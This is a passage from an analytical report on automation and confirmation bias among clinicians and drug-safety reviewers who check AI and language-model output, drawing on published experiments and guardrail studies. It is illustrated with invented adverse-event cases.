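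It is unclear whether the high error rate made the bias look larger or smaller. Twelve mistakes in 40 images give a radiologist many chances to become suspicious, so she might catch a smaller share if the AI made only one mistake in 100. The total harm would still be much lower. At the experiment's error rate, the very experienced radiologists would fail to correct the AI's wrong rating on about 16 of every 100 images, compared with at most one in 100 at an error rate of 1%, even if they caught no mistakes. A real system's errors may also differ in kind from those that researchers invent.

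Missing prompts can also mislead experts. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, but the result resembles Lyell and colleagues' finding about missing alerts.

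*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study from ordinary care of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. The acceptance rate was much lower than in the mammography experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages to a working department.

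In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. At least some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when uncertain.

### Training doctors to question a language model

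Companies often respond to automation bias with training. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

*Trust or Verify?* (2025) is the registration of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors to two equal groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unmodified, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Under the registered plan, doctors would earn points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and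 against them, and for sensible next steps.

Doctors with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was slightly larger for the doctors' top choice of diagnosis, at 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

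The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because three of the six cases contained no deliberate errors in either group and some doctors never looked at the advice. If the average covers all six cases and the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that even AI-trained physicians are vulnerable to automation bias. The trial supports this, but it provides little evidence on whether the training worked. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so unlike Lyell and colleagues' experiment, it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

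*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up from the same university and also a preprint, tested a way to help doctors while they were working. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

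This is encouraging for the CIOMS suggestion that software could attach a confidence score to each output. But the doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The traffic light is also another automated output that people may trust too much. Other models can probably spot an error inserted by researchers more easily than one that all language models tend to make, and a shared error would get a green light. The higher average score could also hide cases where a few doctors rejected correct recommendations because of an amber or red light.

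*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, provides contrary evidence from a working clinic. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, and did hardly better than chance. They interpret this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it cannot establish how often physicians accept a wrong output, because the comparison does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

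### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, or it might just make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

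- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes instead of inventing any. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The other two formats did not improve accuracy over the control group by a statistically significant amount.

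Spitzer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases after reading step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% after seeing the brief output. These figures don't clearly support their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the output was correct, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. This restriction also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

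When the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. They gave that wrong diagnosis in 63.3% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 80.0% when it was not. One might have expected the list to do best, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. But the numbers of cases are small, and the groups faced different errors, because GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and in four with step-by-step reasoning. Some radiologists may also have reached the wrong diagnosis by themselves.

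Visual explanations have not been much more effective. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with an AI prediction. With an added image highlighting the areas that influenced the prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, not a significant further improvement.

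In case processing, whether a reviewer can check an explanation probably matters more than how detailed it is. She can quickly compare a sentence copied from the pharmacist's email with the original. If she is given a fluent paragraph on why the tablet probably caused the low sodium, she has another argument to assess, which may take as long as making the judgement herself.

### Saved effort, earned trust and time pressure

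The usual explanation for automation bias is that accepting a system's output takes less effort than checking it. Schwartz and colleagues describe accepting output at face value as the path of least resistance. Lyell and colleagues cite research consistent with this explanation, in which people who checked more of the relevant information made fewer commission errors. But this correlation may arise because careful people both check more and make fewer mistakes. None of the experiments above showed that changing the effort of checking changed the bias. The complex scenarios were intended to test this, but they may not have been difficult enough.

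Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Saved effort therefore cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice either. A company that logs whether reviewers opened the source document may be measuring only part of the problem.

Participants may also have followed wrong advice because earlier correct outputs led them to trust the system. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions first to build this trust, and Lyell and colleagues showed every student a video of the alerts working properly. Because everyone in each experiment received the same introduction, neither design can separate the effect of trust from other causes. A researcher could separate them by giving half of the participants correct suggestions first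 and the other half a few obvious mistakes.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker still. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same limit, an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so comparing the groups does not show the effect of time pressure. According to Lyell and colleagues, the prevailing view among automation researchers was that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Their students made the errors while doing a single task, so automation bias does not require competing tasks, though these may well make it worse.

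Lyell and colleagues compared how the same students performed with correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts, and Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to sound or flawed recommendations. Because these designs isolate the effect of the advice, both studies are good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but they don't identify the psychological reason.

### From clinicians to case processors

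A case processor usually has a written source to compare with the AI output. In the Cork case, recognising two nights on a medical ward as a hospital admission is much easier than rating an ambiguous mammogram, so processors may be better at catching wrong seriousness labels than the radiologists were at catching wrong ratings. Causality assessment depends more on judgement and is closer to the radiologists' task. Still, the students who followed false alerts could have opened a reliable drug reference from the alert, so showing the source next to the form does not guarantee that a reviewer will use it.

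Missing information, such as the Cork patient's low sodium, is likely to be the harder problem. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study and the breast-screening readers both missed more problems when a system that normally flagged them failed to do so. A form with every other field filled in correctly could have the same effect.

Pre-filled fields may also make acceptance easier than it was for the students, who had to respond to each alert by either removing the medicine or giving a reason to prescribe it. A case processor accepts a pre-filled field by doing nothing, so she would probably let more wrong outputs through, though none of these experiments tested this.

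The participants also handled only six to 60 cases each, while a processor may review the same software's output for months, with many fields in every report. She might learn where the software tends to fail and check those fields more carefully, or she might see so many correct outputs that she stops checking. The experiments were too short to show which is more likely. Experience will probably help, as it did in the mammography experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists there left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

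Many companies already have people, sometimes contractors, enter the data before a reviewer checks it. If people follow wrong advice from a human expert about as readily as from an AI, reviewers may already be missing as large a share of these people's mistakes as they would of an AI's. If software replaced the people entering data, reviewers would then catch roughly the same share of errors, and the quality of the finished reports would depend mainly on whether the software or the people made fewer or less harmful errors.

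## Experiments in which experts rejected correct AI output

The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment also overrode some correct alerts, and experienced professionals have more reason than students to trust their own judgement. The experiments on how professionals respond to output that contradicts them involved pathologists, radiologists, veterinary radiologists and hospital doctors, but no drug safety staff.

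### When the AI shares the expert's mistake

Confirmation bias should also make experts accept wrong outputs that repeat their own errors. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience.

Each participant estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with help from an AI model. Pathologists routinely make these estimates by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely. The researchers used a real model and kept its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

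Because the answers were percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could measure agreement as the distance between two estimates. They analyzed cases in which the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points and the first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these cases, for every extra 10 points between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was about 6 points further from the AI's prediction.

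They acknowledge that this alone does not show confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 40% of the way from her first estimate to the AI's, however far apart the two were, would produce the same pattern. They therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to each estimate when the AI's was close to their own and when it was further away.

| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
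|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |

In the left-hand column, the expert and the AI had both erred in the same direction. The experts gave the AI more weight in these cases and felt surer of the result. Rosbach and colleagues call this *false confirmation*, a term they take from Rosenbacke's study of doctors judging the risk of recurring ear infections. In that study, almost none of the doctors changed a wrong answer after the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. In the Cork case, a wrong "non-serious" label would make the reviewer more certain that this was another harmless dizzy spell.

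The comparison of weights is biased because both columns include only cases in which the final estimate was wrong. If the AI was right and far from the first estimate, an expert who followed it also ended up right, and her case dropped out of the analysis. The right-hand column therefore contains too many experts who ignored good advice, which makes the weight on the AI look lower than it was. Rosbach and colleagues warn that pathologists may dismiss correct outputs that contradict them, but they inferred this from the weights and did not count such rejections.

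The researchers also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images and blurred each of these after 7.5 seconds. The link between the AI's closeness to the expert's first estimate and the expert's agreement with the AI was slightly weaker with the countdown (6 points per 10 overall, 6.5 without the countdown and 5.6 with it), although the researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Overall reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

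Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias takes over when time is short. The rise in reliance was statistically significant, but they do not report a test of whether the link weakened. An expert who has looked at a slide for ten seconds also has less reason to trust her own judgment, so relying on the AI may have been sensible. If the result carries over to case processing, reviewers near a 15-day deadline would accept more AI output, whether right or wrong, so they would make fewer wrongful overrides but also catch fewer errors. However, Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure comes from accumulated work, not from a countdown on each item.

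### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each condition was present. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether it came with an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

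The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Accuracy here means closeness to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, since the average gap between their estimates and the predictions shrank by 18% when they could see them.

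To find out how much weight radiologists gave the AI, Agarwal and colleagues used sessions in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without it. They took the unaided answer as the radiologist's own belief. Using the whole set of cases, they estimated how likely a condition was for each combination of unaided answer and AI prediction. This estimate was the best answer anyone could reach from both sources, and they compared it with the answer the radiologist gave with the AI's help.

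They summarised the difference with two weights, here called *u* and *v*:

log-odds of the final answer = *u* × (evidence from the AI) + *v* × (log-odds of the unaided answer)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist who combined the two sources perfectly would have *u* = *v* = 1. In the model that fitted best, *u* was 0.26 and *v* was 0.88. In two alternative models, *u* was 0.25 and 0.53, still well below *v*.

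For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. She should raise her estimate to 90%, but if she gives the prediction a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to 64%.

The AI made radiologists less accurate when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. Underweighting alone cannot explain this, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains some accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to a second mistake, that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both were based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow might see an AI prediction of 30% and raise her estimate, as if it were new evidence. But given what she had already seen, a prediction that low may be a reason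 to lower her estimate.

Reviewers of drug safety reports could easily make the same mistake, since they and the software read the same email. If the email is ambiguous and both interpret it the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, so a department could have some reviewers who should give the software's output more weight and others who already benefit from it.

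### Confirmation bias, distrust or better information

The radiologists could have given the AI little weight for at least three reasons. They may have discounted predictions that contradicted their first impression, distrusted the AI in general, or had information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues' method largely addresses the last of these. A radiologist's unaided answer already reflects what she learned from the clinical history, so if she was right to prefer her own answer to the AI's, the best combination of the two would also be closer to hers. This holds only to the extent that the probabilities she reported captured everything she knew.

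Outright distrust also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and a summary of its performance, and in a survey at the end only 16% considered it inaccurate. But people may say they trust a tool and still hesitate to act on it. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Their model also uses the same *u* whether the AI's prediction supports or contradicts the radiologist, whereas confirmation bias would make *u* smaller when the two disagree.

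Confirmation bias and distrust of the AI are even harder to tell apart in a yes-or-no field such as seriousness, because a reviewer with either one overrides the output only when she disagrees with it. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists were more willing to accept AI recommendations that matched their own judgement, and those who rated their expertise highest were the most sceptical of recommendations that didn't. That could be confirmation bias, but some of them may have been right to be sceptical.

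A researcher could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Reason for the override | The output agrees with her first judgement | The same output appears under a colleague's name | She has only the information the AI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | She accepts it quickly and feels surer | She still rejects it if it contradicts her | She still rejects it |
| General distrust | She rechecks it anyway | She rejects it less often | She still rejects it |
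| Information the AI lacks | She accepts it | She still rejects it | She rejects it less often |

A company could partly do this with its own records. It would need the reviewer's first judgement, a note of any information she used from outside the report, and a correct answer from someone who had checked the source independently. Suppose the Cork reviewer phones the pharmacist and learns that the customer spent the two nights at her sister's house, not on a ward. She might then be right to override "serious". Without a note of the call, her override would look the same as one based on fifty earlier dizzy spells.

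### Judging before or after seeing the output

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output is useful for research, but it may also change how reviewers work. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave a provisional answer first and could revise it after seeing the output. The AI was a real tool their employer was considering, and the correct answers came from the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.

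Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. Most of this difference came from findings not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

Radiologists usually agree on some findings, so the correct answer is most reliable for those. For these findings, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Their figures give a catch rate (*a*) and a wrongful override rate (*b*) for each way of working. The last row applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, assuming the AI is wrong in 6% of them, as it was across all findings.

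| | AI output shown at once | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *a* | 62% | 66% |
| Wrongful override rate *b* | 4% | 6% |
| Errors per 1,000 outputs (AI alone: 60) | 60 | 77 |

Judging the X-rays before seeing the AI's output made the radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They caught slightly more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct outputs, which were far more common. With so few participants, either difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues had also chosen X-rays on which radiologists tended to disagree, so both groups would probably do better on ordinary ones.

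At these rates, judging first leads to fewer errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. But if a missed AI error does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongful override, judging first does less harm even when the AI is wrong in only 6% of cases. Whether to judge first could therefore depend on the field, even within the same report. A missed serious case may be harmful enough to justify it, while a slightly wrong MedDRA term probably isn't.

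Writing down a provisional answer also seems to have made the radiologists less willing to reconsider it. The eight who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with it. When they had found something critical that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group.

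Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find that radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's output took no longer than those who saw it from the start. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, possibly because those who saw the output from the start spent longer considering it. Those who judged first often gave it only a brief look.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders with 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82% after revising it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis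 and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The doctors in this trial changed their minds much more readily than the veterinary radiologists. Those who answered before seeing the AI's assessment improved their score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing it, and lowered it in 12. The software may partly explain this, because it showed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The doctors then had to keep or revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The doctors were also volunteers, who probably liked the idea of working with AI.

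The trial provides little evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant any errors and the AI outperformed the doctors. It scored 87% by itself (90% according to the paper's abstract), while the doctors scored 75% before they saw its assessment. When a tool is that much better than its users, anything that makes them rely on it more will probably raise their scores. With a tool that was worse than its reviewers, the same reliance could easily lower them.

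Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's answer can influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. The doctor may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly copied her. A company that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore run the model on the original report before anyone enters a judgement, or at least keep that judgement out of the model's input.

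### Override reasons and second readers

Judging a case before seeing the AI output keeps the reviewer's opinion independent, but she may then defend it against a correct output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the advantages of showing the output at once without encouraging people to follow its mistakes. When radiologists disagree with a confident AI output on a critical finding, they could write down their reasons, or a second radiologist's opinion could be required. Fogliato and colleagues did not test either measure.

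Requiring reviewers to write a reason for overriding the AI slows overrides, which should discourage careless ones but may also discourage good ones. If it reduces both by the same proportion, it helps only when reviewers' overrides were adding more errors than they removed, which would be a more serious problem for the company than missing documentation. The requirement can help in other cases only if bad overrides are harder to justify than good ones. The reasons students gave in Lyell and colleagues' experiment offer a little support for this, but every student had to give reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the requirement prevented any mistakes.

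In addition, the students had to justify only their overrides. This rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it could well encourage people to follow wrong advice. A fairer rule would sometimes require reviewers to justify accepting an output too.

Managers may hope that a written reason works by making reviewers feel responsible, but the evidence that feeling responsible helps is mixed. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, gave people an AI-based dashboard for choosing between job applicants. People who read beforehand that the system could make errors checked the information more thoroughly, but those who read about their own responsibility for the decision did not. The paper also cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for performance reduced automation bias. Having to defend a particular decision in writing may be more effective than a general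 reminder of responsibility, though neither study establishes this.

Having a second reader settle disagreements between the first reviewer and the AI looks more promising in theory. If an AI makes 60 errors in 1,000 outputs and the first reviewer gives a provisional answer before seeing each output, then at the veterinary radiologists' rates the reviewer overrides 96 outputs, 40 rightly and 56 wrongly. A second reader who looks only at those 96 and settles 80% of them correctly would reduce the total from 77 errors to about 40. If the first reviewer sees the output immediately, adding the second reader would reduce the total from 60 errors to about 38. The order of review then matters much less, because the second reader corrects most of the wrongful overrides that result from judging first.

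About 20 of the remaining 40 errors are wrong outputs that the first reviewer accepted, including the false confirmations that Rosbach and colleagues describe. The second reader never sees these errors because the first reviewer agreed with the software, so a company would also have to check some of the cases in which they agree.

The calculation assumes that the second reader judges independently, which can be hard to arrange. Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone, so a second person looking at the same screen may add little. A company could show the second reader the source document and the two competing labels without revealing which one came from the software, so that she has no reason to favour the machine or her colleague. The referral should also be automatic, since the veterinary radiologists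 who had committed to an answer were the least likely to ask for help. A second reader is less useful for assessing causality because experts often disagree with each other about it even without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, based on accuracy and the cost of the radiologists' time. In most cases, it was better to leave the decision to the AI or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction than to a radiologist who did. In drug safety case processing, this could mean letting the software code straightforward reports by itself and hiding its suggestions on difficult ones. This would fit poorly with guidance that a person should review each important output. The argument for it also depends on people continuing to misjudge how much weight to give the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more cases would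 have gone to a radiologist with AI assistance if the radiologists had weighted the AI's predictions correctly.

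## Checking case data extracted by a language model

A reviewer can check most extracted case data against the source document, but whether she does depends partly on how the software presents the data. Drug safety researchers have described such software in some detail but have hardly studied the people who check its output.

### A drug company's trial of GPT-4

In use case A of the CIOMS report, a drug company tested whether OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 could extract case data from source documents. Roemming, Hauben and colleagues (2025) describe this proof of concept in *How LLMs Can Advance Safety Case Intake*. Older software that picked out drug names, events and countries had not consistently improved the company's case intake under real conditions. CIOMS warns that its use cases predate its guidance and may not reflect all of its principles.

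The company first converted the documents to a uniform format and removed details that could identify patients. GPT-4 then filled in a template that listed the data points, from simple demographics to laboratory values, with hints about where to find them. Finally, for fields that accept only certain entries, other software matched GPT-4's answers to the permitted values. The reviewer received the pre-filled fields and a copy of the source document with references and highlighted key terms.

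Match scores for the extracted fields ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical study cases and from 60% to 100% for cases from patient support programmes, which companies run for people taking their medicines. Scores ranged from 67% to 100% for cases from the medical literature, but there were too few of these cases for a robust evaluation.

The company also timed the work, randomly assigning four experienced professionals to process documents either by hand or with pre-filled fields. Pre-filling saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies roughly 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the model. On average, the model extracted 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4 needed manual correction.

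If this 3.5% correction rate counts only what the reviewers changed, the model's error rate could be much higher. Assuming the reviewers never changed a correct output, the model made 4.8 errors per case if they caught half of its errors, and 12 if they caught a fifth.

Use case A does not report whether the finished records were equally accurate with and without the model. Reviewers with a pre-filled form may therefore have saved some of the 20 minutes by spending less time reading the source. With only four people, some of the difference could also be due to individual differences in working speed.

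The main control was that a person checked every output. According to CIOMS, this "ensures robustness of all extraction outputs", although its main text acknowledges that human review does not guarantee accuracy. The company also kept the model fixed and planned to test each new version on a broad set of cases before release. It could use the reviewers' corrections to improve the instructions it gave the model, but these corrections would not include errors that reviewers missed, and they could make the instructions worse if reviewers had changed correct outputs.

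CIOMS mentions strategies for managing the risk of false positives, such as an event that the model wrongly adds to the record, but not the risk of omissions. The controls it describes cover only the tool's specification and development, so use case A provides no evidence about reviewers who have checked the same model's output for months.

### One letter and its pre-filled record

In another invented case, a family doctor in Leeds writes to the manufacturer of a gout tablet on 24 August 2026:

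> Mr T, 58, started your gout tablet on 3 August. I added trimethoprim on 14 August for a urine infection. On 17 August he came out in an itchy rash on his arms and chest. The infirmary admitted him overnight on the 18th as a precaution and he went home well. Either drug could be the cause, so I have stopped both. The rash is fading.

The language model produces this record:

| Field | Model's output | Correct entry |
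|---|---|---|
| Patient | Male, 58 | Same |
| First suspect medicine | Gout tablet, from 3 August | Same |
| Second suspect medicine | *(empty)* | Trimethoprim, from 14 August |
| Reaction | Itchy rash | Same |
| Onset of reaction | 14 August | 17 August |
| Serious | Yes (hospital admission) | Same |
| Outcome | Recovering | Same |

Automation bias could lead the reviewer to accept the wrong onset date, a commission error. She can find the mistake by comparing the onset field with one sentence in the letter. But the wrong date, 14 August, appears in the letter as the day the doctor added trimethoprim. If the software links the field to that date, a reviewer who follows the link still has to notice that it isn't the onset date. Confirmation bias adds to the risk if she knows that rashes with this tablet usually start after about 11 days, because 14 August fits that pattern.

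Automation bias could also cause an omission error, in which the reviewer doesn't notice that trimethoprim is missing. The reviewer has no wrong value to compare with the letter and no reference to follow. Many reports name only one suspect medicine, so an empty line for a second one looks normal.

A reviewer can find wrong values by checking each entry in the form against the letter, but to find missing values she has to read the letter and check that each fact in it has an entry in the form. A pre-filled form encourages the first kind of check. She could correctly compare all 69 data points of a typical record in use case A with the source and still miss a second drug that the form omits.

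Highlighting the extracted terms could help a reviewer quickly find a medicine the model missed, such as trimethoprim, if she looks for medicine names without a highlight. But if she reads only the highlighted words, she will skip it.

The seriousness flag is correct, but confirmation bias could lead the reviewer to change it. She may think of itchy rashes as minor, and the letter gives some support for that view, since the infirmary admitted the man "as a precaution" and he went home well. But an overnight admission still meets the hospitalisation criterion. If she changes the flag to "non-serious", the company's EU deadline moves from 15 days to 90. Automation bias would help here, because it would make her more likely to leave the flag alone.

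The two errors also make the record more convincing. The letter describes a rash three days after the patient started a new antibiotic. The form instead records the rash as occurring 11 days into treatment with the only suspect medicine, and nothing on the form looks inconsistent.

General advice to be more sceptical might help the reviewer catch the wrong date, but it could also encourage her to override the seriousness flag. It would probably do little to help her notice the missing trimethoprim, because the form has no output about it for her to question.

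### What guardrails check

Companies can add guardrails, which are automatic checks that block or flag a model's output before or during human review. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested three guardrails on real case reports from the drug company GSK, which paid for the study. The results below come from this 2024 preprint. *Scientific Reports* published a version in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

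Hakim and colleagues fine-tuned mt5-xl, a fairly small language model, on GSK's reports to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives. This task differs from filling in fields, but it also requires the model to preserve the drugs, events and dates in the source. Drug safety experts examined its output for 210 cases and found errors in dates or times in 60% of them, in drug names in 59% and in adverse events in 66%. Newer models would probably do much better.

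The first guardrail checks whether a document looks like a case report. It represents each document as a list of numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for known reports. A company can discard documents that are far from known reports or send them to a person.

Hakim and colleagues tested this check on 80 real case reports and 25 other texts, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. The check scored an AUROC of 0.80, which means it would rate a random irrelevant text as more unusual than a random genuine report about 80% of the time. A threshold strict enough to stop most irrelevant texts could therefore also stop some genuine reports. A reviewer can recover those only if the software flags them instead of discarding them. Unusual reports, which may describe a new problem, could be at particular risk.

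The second guardrail searches the source and the output for names of drugs and adverse events, using GSK's own drug dictionary and MedDRA, and raises an alarm if a name appears in only one of the two texts. It can recognise a brand name and a generic name as the same drug. Any mismatch takes the case out of normal processing until software or a person resolves it.

For the Leeds letter, this check would find trimethoprim in the source but not in the form. Because it compares the two texts in both directions, it warns the reviewer about an omission she might never have noticed. But if the model had wrongly listed trimethoprim as another medicine the patient was taking instead of a suspect drug, the name would appear in both texts and the check would not flag the error.

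Hakim and colleagues tested the name check on 20 randomly chosen cases from the 210. It caught every drug name that the model had invented, but 20 cases are too few to show that it always catches invented names. The check missed some misspelled drug names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same text.

For adverse events, the check found many mismatches even in existing human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because adverse event terms contain more ordinary words than drug names do. If most alarms are false, reviewers may learn to dismiss the true ones too.

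The third guardrail highlights words that the model was unsure about. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Hakim and colleagues measured its uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each option, and the sum covers all options. With logarithms to base 2, if the model gives 14 August and 17 August a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1. If it gives 14 August 99% and 17 August 1%, the entropy is 0.08. The wrong date in the Leeds record would therefore get a strong highlight only if the model had also given other dates a substantial probability.

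Hakim and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each case and found that it was higher for clinically accurate translations than for inaccurate ones. The model seems to have been more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. They call this counterintuitive and say it needs further investigation. The result concerns whole cases, and they gave only one worked example of highlighting individual words, so the highlights might still help a reviewer find mistakes within a case. But their study gives no good reason to trust a case more because it has few highlights.

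| Item in the Leeds record | Name check | Uncertainty highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong onset date | No alarm, because it does not check dates | Highlight only if the model was unsure |
| Missing trimethoprim | Alarm | No highlight, because there is no word to highlight |
| Correct but surprising "serious" | No alarm | A highlight could encourage a wrongful override |

Confirmation bias explains the last entry. A reviewer who already doubts that a rash is serious may treat a highlight as proof that she is right, rather than only as a reason to check the letter again.

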